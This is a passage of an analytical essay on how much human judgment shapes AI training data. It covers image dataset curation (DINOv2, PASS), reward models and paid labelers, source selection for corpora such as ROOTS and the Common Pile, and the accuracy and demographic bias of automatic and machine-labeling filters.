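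Lao uses this to explain why the DINO models' ImageNet scores dropped when their training pictures became more generic. In Lao's account, the objective still treated all parts of a picture as the same thing when that was no longer true. That may well be right, but ImageNet's test pictures also center on objects, so a model trained on similar pictures would have an advantage on that test whatever its objective.

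Later results also make the drop look less general. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) applied DINO training to two billion web pictures, which were less curated than DINOv2's. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on ImageNet after seeing two billion pictures in training and 86.5% after eight billion, counting repeats. So generic data need not hurt if there is enough of it and the model is large. The comparison isn't clean, because the model's size changed along with the data, and the web pictures were still curated to some degree. Lao's broader claim still holds, but training may depend less on object-centered pictures than the drop suggests.

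DINOv2 is better evidence for him in another respect, because ImageNet's labelers contributed to it directly. Oquab and colleagues began with several curated datasets, including the full ImageNet, and with 1.2 billion pictures from the web. A network trained on ImageNet's pictures turned every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures got similar numbers. For each picture in a large curated dataset, the program then fetched the nearest web pictures, typically four. For small datasets, it sorted the web pictures into clusters and sampled from the cluster each curated picture belonged to.

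In this way, a vote that someone cast on Mechanical Turk in 2009 could bring four unseen pictures into a dataset in 2023. The method is still in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* used it to build a dataset of 160.75 million pictures, about five-sixths of them found by retrieval. The old votes influence what the new models learn, but the voters were judging whether a picture showed a whippet or a Burmese cat. If one of the voyeuristic photographs that Prabhu and Birhane found were among the starting pictures, the program would look for its nearest neighbors too. Oquab and colleagues did run a nudity filter over the web pictures, which would have removed some of those neighbors, and they blurred identifiable faces.

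This kind of influence falls well short of oversight. ImageNet's workers did not know that their votes would later be used to select web pictures, and they could not have withdrawn those votes. The researchers who chose the starting datasets have a better claim to be overseers, because they could refuse a whole source and they published a list of the ones they used. However, they did not inspect the retrieved pictures individually.

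Text corpora have a similar history. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. The voters were judging what belonged on Reddit, and they did not represent the general population. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The voters' taste shaped the corpus, but they had no particular reason to look for unreliable sources. Bender and colleagues also cite a later examination of GPT-2's data that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites.

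Lao's concern is scientific, and he doesn't claim that any of this is oversight. Researchers credit a new method with abilities that may come from someone else's choice of pictures, and few of them trace where those abilities came from. He examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found that from 2020 to 2025 a growing share relied on a model that others had already trained. A few model families, including DINO and CLIP, accounted for much of this. A few teams' decisions about data can therefore affect many systems whose developers have never seen the data.

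Lao considers the objection that every learning method depends on human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised is mostly a matter of words. He accepts the premise and replies that people should then write those choices down. He proposes a checklist for researchers to fill in, including their data sources, their filtering rules, and the alterations that their objective treats as harmless. The proposal concedes a good deal to people who think something has been lost, because there would be less need for a checklist if human supervision had survived in a form that outsiders could check.

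### Labelers after pretraining

Another reply to the claim of loss is that human judgment moved. People now compare the answers of a pretrained model, and their preferences shape the finished chatbot. They can't compare every answer it will ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer:

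$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. So a limited number of comparisons can affect a vast number of answers that no one reads.

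The formula and the labeler's task both contain a prompt and two answers, but not the pretraining corpus. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the work through a former content marketer who goes by Katya. She took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. With several hundred others, she wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started. In her next one, she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

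Katya met some of the conditions for effective oversight but not others. She read each item closely, with hours for a single task in the first project, and her ratings left a record. She had far more room for judgment than someone clicking on pictures of cats. But she did not know the purpose of the work and had no access to the data the model had learned from. If an answer repeated something from a stolen book or a hoax website, she could have found out only by recognizing it.

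Machines have since taken over part of this work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in a person's place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. An influential example is Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two candidate answers and an AI evaluator picks the better one. These choices can train a reward model just as human choices do, at much lower cost. But any bias or overconfidence in the AI evaluator can distort what the chatbot learns, which is why, according to the review, many systems keep some human supervision.

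For some tasks, developers no longer need human preferences because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs, and the model trains on the result. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) attributes substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming to this method. For "fuzzy" tasks, which have no objective check, it proposes that an expert score individual attempts and write detailed comments on them. Developers then train a stand-in reward model on the comments and use it to guide further training until the expert provides new ones. Stand-ins trained only on the scores were much less robust, so the comments contained useful information missing from the scores.

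Human labor has therefore shifted toward work that programs can't check, and it has become more expensive. Recruiters offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like, since a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested by running it, as code can.

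That is the same order of magnitude as the $3.5 billion it would cost to pay people ten dollars an hour to read K2-Horizon's web text once. The comparison is rough because the spending covers many companies and several years, but it suggests that money alone doesn't explain why nobody reads the corpus. Developers pay for human judgment on a large scale when it makes their models better at something they can sell.

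### Correction after the model has learned

People who judge answers have an advantage over people who screen documents because they see what the model does. A harmful answer can draw on many documents that are each harmless, so a screener reading them one by one would have no reason to reject any. An offensive document may also be useful, because a model trained on text without slurs will have trouble recognizing one. Rejecting bad answers addresses the behavior directly and leaves the knowledge available for better uses.

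When a labeler rejects the embezzlement advice in Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model becomes less likely to give that advice, but it keeps the knowledge from pretraining that made it possible. The labeler's choice does not change the corpus, and there is evidence that a capability is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Rejecting the source documents before training would have kept them from the model, but only if somebody had found them all.

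Labelers can also judge only the answers they are shown. If no prompt in the project touches on a subject, nobody finds out what the model would have written about it. This is the recall problem again, since it is easy to check whether rejected answers deserved rejection but hard to know how many bad answers the prompts never elicited. Reviewing the corpus item by item would cover every document without anyone having to think of the right question.

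Improving a model's answers does not resolve some complaints about its training data. Post-training can teach a chatbot not to quote a novel or describe a private photograph, but a novelist who never imagined her book being used to train a model objects to its use in training at all. Only someone who could remove the book from the dataset before training could have respected her wishes. A labeler comparing two answers would not know the book was there.

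## Choosing sources and checking unlabeled data by hand

People can still decide what goes into a training set that nobody has to label. They can look at individual pictures or documents and throw some out (an item-level veto), or they can accept or refuse a whole website, archive or video channel (a source-level veto).

### A picture collection without people

In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built a collection of pictures for self-supervised training by vetoing individual images. They wanted a substitute for ImageNet, partly because ImageNet includes photographs of people who never agreed to be in it. They excluded all pictures of people, since a checker can easily see whether a picture shows a person but can't easily judge whether that person consented.

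They started from a public set of about 100 million Flickr pictures that no search engine had selected. They kept the 17 million under a license that lets anyone reuse a picture with credit, then dropped damaged files and blank images, which left 10 million. Next they used a face detector and a body detector to remove pictures that seemed to show people, which left 6 million. The face detector rejected a picture at a confidence of only 2%, so it must have rejected many with no face in them. The team then allowed each photographer at most 80 pictures and sent roughly 1.5 million to an annotation company.

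The company's labelers sorted these into "OK" and "not OK" over three weeks. A picture was not OK if it showed a person or a body part, personal information such as a name, signature or license plate, or offensive content such as nudity or blood. ImageNet's workers had no "not OK" option. No model learns to reproduce the labelers' answers, so they are not labels. The labelers flagged about 2% of the pictures, or some 30,000, mostly for license plates. The detection programs had already removed 4 million.

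Asano and colleagues checked 2,000 of the decisions and found 15 pictures the labelers had wrongly flagged and 2 minor cases they had missed. If that sample was typical, the labelers had flagged about 40 of the 2,000, 25 of them correctly. That would make their precision about 60% and their recall above 90%, though the recall figure is very rough because it is based on only 27 pictures. At the same rate of misses, the finished set of 1,440,191 pictures would contain about 1,400 that should have been removed. The wrong flags mattered little because the team had millions of spare pictures.

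The labelers earned 150% of the local minimum wage. The paper doesn't give the total they were paid, but it can't have been large. Looking once at each of 1.5 million pictures takes about 210 hours at the speed Li assumed for ImageNet, and about one working year at a tenth of that speed.

### Models that trained on PASS

To compare the datasets, the team trained the same kind of model without labels on ImageNet, on ImageNet minus its pictures of people, and on PASS. For the first four tests in the table, they froze the model and trained one new layer on top of it, and the scores are percentages of correct answers. For the last two, they retrained the whole model on the new task, and the scores are average precision out of 100.

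| Test | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Kinds of places | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Plant specimens | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Finding people in photographs | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Mapping people's poses | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

PASS did worst on ImageNet's own categories and on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all occur in ImageNet. The absence of people explains little of this, because removing people from ImageNet lowered the score on ImageNet's categories by 2 points, while switching to PASS lowered it by 8. The score rose to 62.4 when the team picked people-free Flickr pictures to match ImageNet's mix of categories, so most of the gap probably comes from ImageNet's choice of subjects.

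The last two rows are more surprising because the PASS model had trained on almost no pictures of people before it was retrained to find them. The retraining did use labeled pictures of people, which other datasets still have to supply. PASS also scored lower at outlining objects from about 1,200 categories, with 16.6 against 18.9 for a model trained on ImageNet with its labels. The team could do only one training run per setting, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful.

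In an image dataset, at least one the size of ImageNet, people can check every image and reject harmful ones with little loss in quality. That isn't practical for a text corpus the size of K2-Horizon's, so people who want to control which text is included have to accept or reject it in larger units.

### Choosing sources for BLOOM

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a research collaboration with more than a thousand participants, trained it on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus by size. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made web crawl. Even this much human choice is unusual. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys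 55 technical reports and lists ROOTS as one of three cases of human involvement.

McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*, describe part of the selection process. In late 2021 BigScience held online events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants filled in a form for each source they proposed, such as a newspaper, a radio station or an existing dataset. The main aim was to cover each language's regions and dialects. Participants also recorded who controlled the source, what license it had and whether it contained personal data. The form's instructions were to assume that it did unless they had a good reason to think otherwise.

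Language communities chose the data only in a loose sense. Only 41 people submitted entries at these events. Eleven of them answered a later survey, and three of those had added sources for almost all the project's languages, most of which they did not know. By mid-December the catalogue had 192 entries, 71 of which gave no information about licensing. The form had no question about quality, and a check by a second person was optional.

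The catalogue later grew to 252 sources, and participants also proposed several hundred websites. Together these gave 614 web domains. Laurençon and colleagues took every page that Common Crawl had stored under those domains in 18 of its snapshots. This produced text for 539 domains, and they then dropped the domains with too little text.

The team added crawled text because the selected text was about a third short of what they needed to make good use of their computing budget. They also wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on crawled text. Native speakers kept some control over the crawled text by setting the filter thresholds, and the team used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which speakers had done so.

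The 62% figure also overstates how much of the data people chose. It includes WuDao, a Chinese web crawl that makes up a significant part of the Chinese text. Somebody at BigScience approved WuDao as a source but did not approve the individual websites in it.

### Approving sources by their license

Several newer corpora use only sources that someone approved, mainly on the basis of their licenses. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources whose owners allow anyone to use, change and share it. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) does the same for German, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, plus larger amounts of English and program code, for a Dutch national language model.

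The Dutch team's procedure goes furthest. The team runs a sample of each candidate dataset through its filters, and people then read examples, particularly ones that only just passed, to see the worst of what would get in. The team then analyzes the risks and can still reject the whole dataset for harmful language, personal information or poor quality. If it accepts a risky dataset, it will generally repeat that dataset less often in training, and it publishes the dataset's risk level. The team accepted some archives that it knew contained a lot of harmful material, because they also hold much of Dutch cultural history, and it recorded this reason.

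The teams disagree about some sources. Kandpal and colleagues refused OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they did not trust the licenses attached to them. They worried about "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a license they had no right to give. van Oort and colleagues accepted material from both sources. This material makes up 48 billion of their 207 billion English tokens and, translated by machine, 6.2 billion of their Dutch tokens. But they refused Wikipedia, which the Common Pile includes. Wikipedia's license requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, and they thought this requirement might extend to a model.

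At least one team was presumably wrong about OpenAlex. But both published their decisions, so an outsider can find the disagreement, examine the reasons and decide which team to agree with.

### One approval, millions of documents

Judging whole sources is most effective when it is used to exclude them. A team that leaves out Reddit, as the Dutch team did, also leaves out everything on Reddit that nobody would have thought to look for, apart from copies on other sites. Recall, the hardest thing to establish for a filter, is therefore not a problem, but precision is lower because the good pages are removed too.

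Approving a source is a much weaker check than labeling each example. Kandpal and colleagues added over 2.7 million documents by accepting a single source, the US Government Publishing Office. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and got 1.1 million videos, which would take one person about 235 working years to watch. They also accepted about 330,000 wikis because the wikis' metadata listed an open license, and later had to remove some that appeared to consist of copied song lyrics or transcripts.

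The team checked licenses by hand for the 1,000 web domains that contributed the most text, and kept only 537. A program had already found an open license on pages from all of these domains, but the license often covered only part of the content, such as a picture. No one did a comparable check of the text itself.

Reading a sample helps less than one might hope. van Oort and colleagues used a program to replace personal information in their corpus, then read 100 documents and found none that it had missed. If $p$ is the share of documents with a miss, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is

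$$(1-p)^{100}$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is about 3%. The corpus includes more than 750,000 Dutch court rulings, and 3% of those would be over 22,000 documents. The team acknowledges that some personal information may remain.

Problems can also arise after people choose the sources. The ROOTS team chose to include code from GitHub, but a bug made its software keep only files under the GPL family of licenses.

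### What it costs in data and quality

The best result for approved sources comes from the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and compared it with models of the same size, including Meta's first Llama model, trained on as much unlicensed text. Their model scored higher on more than half of the tests and was especially good at programming and at questions that require knowledge.

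The model trained on the Common Pile did worse on tests of everyday common sense. The team cites research suggesting that one of these tests, HellaSwag, depends on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this text, because few people attach an open license to a blog post about their hobby. In a smaller experiment with equal amounts of data, a model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl without license restrictions, also beat one trained on the Common Pile on most tests.

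The shortage of text is a bigger problem. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. When Kandpal and colleagues extended their own training to 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The loss can be even greater in a smaller language. van Oort and colleagues began with 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch web text that seemed to have a Creative Commons license, and about 40 million remained after they removed text with unsuitable licenses and checked the larger domains by hand. They made up for some of the shortage with about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, who agreed to this use. That is clearer consent than an open license, because a writer who chose one may never have thought of language models. But the team publishes only descriptions of these texts, so outsiders can't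 read them, whereas anyone can download the Common Pile.

Most of these losses come from the licensing rule, not from human review. Checking a thousand domains is a modest job, and a team that approved sources on other grounds, such as reliability or the absence of abuse, could keep far more text, including many of the blogs that the licensing rule excludes. Someone would still have to make each decision and record the reason.

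## Automatic filters and machine labelers

Most pretraining text comes from web pages that nobody picked individually. When unsuitable pages are filtered out, a program usually does it. People would need about 176,000 working years to read K2-Horizon's web text, but a program can examine every page and remove any of them. Whether this makes up for the lack of human review depends on how often the program is wrong and whether anyone notices its errors.

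### How a filter chooses what to keep

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. A program drops any sentence or page that contains one. Anyone can read the list, but the filter ignores context, so it treats a word in a medical leaflet the same as in pornography. A similar filter uses a list of blocked websites. A program helped compile the one for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon language models.

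Quality filters compare a page with text that somebody already trusts. Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt a filter of the kind that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They took 50,000 Wikipedia documents as good examples and 50,000 random web pages as bad ones. Their program turns each document $d$ into a list of 1,000 numbers, $\phi(d)$, which roughly reflect the words in it, and learns a weight for each number from the examples. It then keeps a new document if

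$$w \cdot \phi(d) \geq \tau$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\tau$ is a threshold that the builders choose. With this method nobody has to define quality. The standard is whatever distinguishes Wikipedia from a random web page, and that includes its tone and its choice of subjects.

Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments that people have labeled as abusive or harmless. They then estimate the probability that a new sentence is toxic, and the dataset's builders drop sentences that score above a threshold, such as 0.8. These filters therefore still rely on human labeling, but on a small scale.

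Since 2024, many builders have taken the labels from a large language model instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored a sample of pages for educational value. Because the large model is too expensive to run on billions of pages, the builders trained a small classifier to reproduce its scores, a technique called distillation. They then ran the classifier over the whole crawl and kept the pages that scored above a threshold.

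Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that a single score for educational value mixes several properties together. A page can teach well and still contain advertising or someone's private details. Filtering by this score also increases the share of history and science and reduces the share of entertainment, business and travel.

### What model developers report

Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the filtering described in the 55 technical reports they studied into eight strategies. A model can appear in more than one row of the table, and a family of models usually counts once.

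| Strategy | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only collections that researchers already trust | 7 |
| Document seeding | Pick pages by a rule of thumb, such as Reddit votes for a link | 5 |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble trusted text | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a program scores as abusive | 4 |
| Rules | Drop text that contains listed words or breaks simple rules | 3 |
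| Blocked addresses | Drop everything from listed websites | 1 |
| Human involvement | Ask people to choose sources or label examples | 3 |
| Safety policy | Rely on the developer's own policy and judgment | 4 |
| No filtering mentioned | | 10 |

The first strategy is to use no filter. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and BookCorpus without any quality check, and Bandy and Vincent later found 98 empty files in BookCorpus.

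The three models with human involvement are BLOOM, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. For LaMDA, crowd workers wrote prompts, which Google used to build a set of questions and answers labeled for harm. This is closer to judging answers in post-training than to checking pretraining text. BLOOM is a better example of human control over the corpus, but people chose websites and datasets rather than individual documents.

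The ten models whose reports mention no filtering include GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Their developers may well have filtered a lot, but outsiders can't tell from the reports. Some of the other reports are hardly more informative. Google's report on Gemini mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies", which leaves open what the policies cover and how much text the filtering removed. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, most developers stopped publishing the code and results of their filtering after a wave of careful documentation around 2021. K2-Horizon, which is newer than their survey, is one of the exceptions.

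### Whom the filters remove

To see how filters affect text about different people, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. A program found the names of people in the text and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions. They then ran seven filters over the text and measured the percentage of mentions each one removed. Their term "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

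| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
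| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list, which became well known through the C4 corpus, removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. An audit of C4 found a similar effect on minorities. The list's most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Part of the gap between women and men comes from removals that the list's users want, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women named in sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. But film actors and directors also ranked high. The true gap may be even wider, because sentences about men called Dick presumably inflate the men's figure.

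The five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms, included "married to" and "of white". A filter that drops every sentence containing "married to" will remove a lot of harmless biography. "Slave" was another frequent match, so filtering on it would also remove sentences from histories of slavery.

The toxicity classifiers removed little, and they disagreed about what to remove. Perspective, a scoring service from Google, flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. These counts don't establish which program was right, but a developer who picks one of them also picks its definition of harm, which the developer may not have read.

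Quality filters removed far more text, and men lost a larger share of their mentions than women. One might hope that such aggressive filters would at least catch most of the harmful material along the way. They didn't. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. For the Reddit filter the figures were 55% and 69.3%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is no proxy for safety. Their numbers suggest something slightly worse, namely that a flagged sentence was *more* likely than an ordinary one to survive. (The flags came from the same rough programs, so some of those sentences were surely harmless.)

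The experiment covers only people with a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata has more entries for Westerners and for men. The experiment also can't measure what happens to text that refers to a group without naming anyone.

Filters can be just as uneven across languages and subjects. Idahl and colleagues note that a rule requiring punctuation at the end of a sentence fails for languages that don't use it. Reflection, an American AI developer, tested a standard set of rules on the mathematics, programming and science pages it had selected for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of that text, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Reflection noticed because it valued those pages, but a community that loses pages the same way depends on someone at the developer to look for them.

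### Labeling whole corpora by machine

A filter normally leaves only the documents it kept. Some teams now attach several labels to every document first and decide later which documents to drop. The company Essential AI did this for 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). Idahl and colleagues have published over three billion annotations from their machine labeler, propella-1. *K2-Horizon* reports scores for all 7.75 billion of its web documents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlas, which labeled 1.5 trillion tokens with about 33,000 concepts.

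| System | Who wrote the categories | Comparison | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential-Web | Mostly librarians, educators and other data teams, for earlier schemes | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,888 documents | Lists of 72 mathematics and programming web addresses |
| propella-1 | Its developers, in an 8,000-word manual | Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,000 documents | Hand-labeling of a few training documents that commercial models refused |
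| K2-Horizon | Developers of ready-made classifiers | None on this corpus | Staff reading random documents |
| Atlas | A language model, apart from some short lists | A language model acting as judge | Ratings for samples of 50 passages; a study of 100 concepts |

Essential AI's twelve categories cover subject, type of page, difficulty, quality and errors left by the crawler. The subject codes come from a free counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System, and two other categories come from a scheme that educators use to classify learning goals. Essential AI used a large model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label a sample of 104.6 million documents. It then trained a model about one-sixtieth the size to imitate those labels, and ran the smaller model on 512 processors to label the whole corpus in about a week.

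A short database query can now produce a chemistry corpus, but none of the twelve categories records whether a page is abusive, exposes someone's private life or was included without its author's permission. K2-Horizon has the same gap, because its scores measure educational value and other kinds of quality, and its added labels cover only topic and format. propella-1 does better, with 18 properties that include a five-level safety rating and a yes-or-no label for personal information.

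How good are the labels? The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two labelers for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of documents on which two labelers agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of documents and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Essential AI's small labeler scored 0.71 on a random sample, averaged over the categories. It was good at identifying broad subjects (0.88) and poor at spotting text garbled by the crawler (0.27). The test was fairly lenient, because a labeler could give two answers in a category and one match was enough.

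The reference labels in this comparison came from two commercial language models, GPT-4o and Claude. *Essential-Web v1.0* calls them "gold annotators", a term that normally means human experts. High agreement therefore means that several models apply the definitions alike. They may all be right, but they may also share mistakes because they learned from much of the same web text. ImageNet's table of votes had a similar weakness, since it measured how well two or three workers predicted the opinion of ten.

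propella-1's largest version scored 0.779 out of 1 on a mix of agreement measures, with Gemini 3 Pro's answers as the reference. It had learned from the answers of several leading models. If an earlier Gemini was among them, part of the score reflects imitation of the same family. Idahl and colleagues had people label training documents by hand only where the commercial models' content filters had refused to process them. So the human labelers got some of the most troubling documents in the sample, for the practical reason that no machine would take them.

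Essential AI did use human judgment to estimate recall. People picked 42 web addresses where at least 90% of the pages were about mathematics, and the labeler identified 97.6% of the pages from those addresses as mathematics. It gave that label to only about 0.5% of the whole crawl. This is a good result, but pages on sites devoted to mathematics are easy to label, and the test left out mathematics on other sites, such as a proof posted in a gardening forum.

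K2-Horizon's team combined three ready-made quality classifiers by assigning each document to a tier based on its highest score, so one high score could put a document in the top tier even if the other two were low. ImageNet did nearly the opposite, usually requiring several people to agree before a picture was included. Taking the highest score is sensible when the concern is losing good text, but it would be reckless for safety, because a page that two classifiers rated as dangerous could be included if the third rated it safe.

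Atlas started without categories. Madsen and colleagues had Mistral Small 3.1, a language model, write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. A program sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning. Mistral then rated how coherent each cluster was, the team discarded about 17,000, and Mistral named and described the rest. After merging near-duplicates, the team trained a smaller model to find the resulting concepts in 11 billion passages. People wrote only the short lists of categories, which cover tone, references to demographic groups and eight labels relevant to AI alignment.

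A single model tagged the text, vetted the clusters and named them, so it could have given a plausible name to a meaningless cluster. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues asked nine annotators to name 100 concepts, showing them only the words most typical of each. The annotators found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated competing names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and other annotators' names averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

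That is the most careful human check in any of the four projects, and the names did well. But 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the total, and a good name doesn't guarantee that the labeler attaches it to the right passages. To check the assignments, the team relied on a model's ratings of 4.93 million of them, which averaged 2.94 on a five-point scale where a 2 was enough to count as success. Recall is unknown because the training data recorded only which concepts a passage had, so a missing label could mean that the concept was absent or that the tagging missed it.

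### When harmful documents are rare

Even an accurate filter performs badly on something rare. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of K2-Horizon's 7.75 billion documents is seriously harmful, and that a filter, good by ordinary standards, catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are invented.

There are then 77,500 harmful documents. The filter catches about 73,600 and misses about 3,900. It also flags 1% of the harmless documents, which is about 77.5 million. Its precision is

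$$\frac{73{,}625}{73{,}625 + 77{,}499{,}225} \approx 0.00095$$

so only about one flagged document in 1,050 is harmful.

A developer could drop everything the filter flags. This would remove 1% of the corpus, far less than quality filters remove, and the loss would be acceptable if the false alarms fell evenly on all kinds of text. The experiment with names suggests that they don't. A loss of 77.5 million pages would go unnoticed if it were spread evenly, but those pages could include nearly everything that some small community has written.

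Alternatively, people could read the flagged documents before anyone drops them. At the reading speed assumed earlier for the whole corpus, this would take about 3.5 million hours, or $35 million at ten dollars an hour. Reading the whole corpus would cost $3.5 billion, so the filter makes it possible for a large company to afford human review of everything flagged. But the work would be miserable. Each reader would find one harmful document in about 48 hours of reading, and few would probably still be paying attention when it came.

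The missed documents are harder to find because they make up only about one in every two million that the filter let through. Someone could spend 23 working years reading a million of the documents it let through and, more likely than not, find none that it missed.

Reflection estimated recall on scanned documents with a method that takes less work. The program that converts scans into text sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. These failures are rare, so a random sample would contain too few of them. Reflection's engineers sampled more heavily among pages that looked likely to have this problem, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a page with a 1 in 1,000 chance counted as 1,000 pages. They found that their repetition filter had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, with false alarms on 0.06% of clean pages.

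The same method would work for harmful documents, provided that some program could detect at least weak signs of harm in most of them. A harmful page without such signs would have a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight, so the estimate would change greatly depending on whether the sample included one. Precision would stay low. If the filter in the invented example had Reflection's false-alarm rate of 0.06%, it would still flag about 4.6 million harmless documents, and fewer than 2% of the flagged documents would be harmful. Harm is also much harder to recognize than repetition.

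### What Reflection measured and what it left out

Reflection gives precision, recall and false-alarm rates for its filters against repeated text and blank pages, but not for its safety filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates so that the model would memorize less, filtered out content that is "not safe for work", and removed or masked some personal data. The paragraph doesn't define the categories, give a threshold or state how much text the filtering removed. At the end, Reflection promises that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". This suggests that Beam's filtering did not include it, and that Reflection had no filter like those some developers have built against dangerous knowledge.

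The same report explains its quality filtering clearly, giving the amount of English web text left after each step. The text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after near-duplicates were removed, 14.9 trillion after simple rules were applied, and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier was used. Reflection also trained test models to measure how much computing its choices saved.

A developer might withhold a safety filter's word lists and thresholds so that nobody can write text to slip past it, but that is no reason to withhold the amount of text removed or the error rates. It seems more likely that developers leave these figures out because they have less incentive to measure them. Improving a quality filter raises a model's test scores, so engineers measure it, while a mistake in safety filtering can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

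### Where people still decide

Human judgment enters these systems at only a few points, but each decision made there can affect a vast number of annotations. Idahl and colleagues wrote propella-1's manual in about two weeks, and three billion annotations now rely on its definitions. The manual is public, so an outsider can read all 8,000 words in about 34 minutes and object to any of them. ImageNet's list of category names was just as easy to read, but its builders reviewed it only after ten years.

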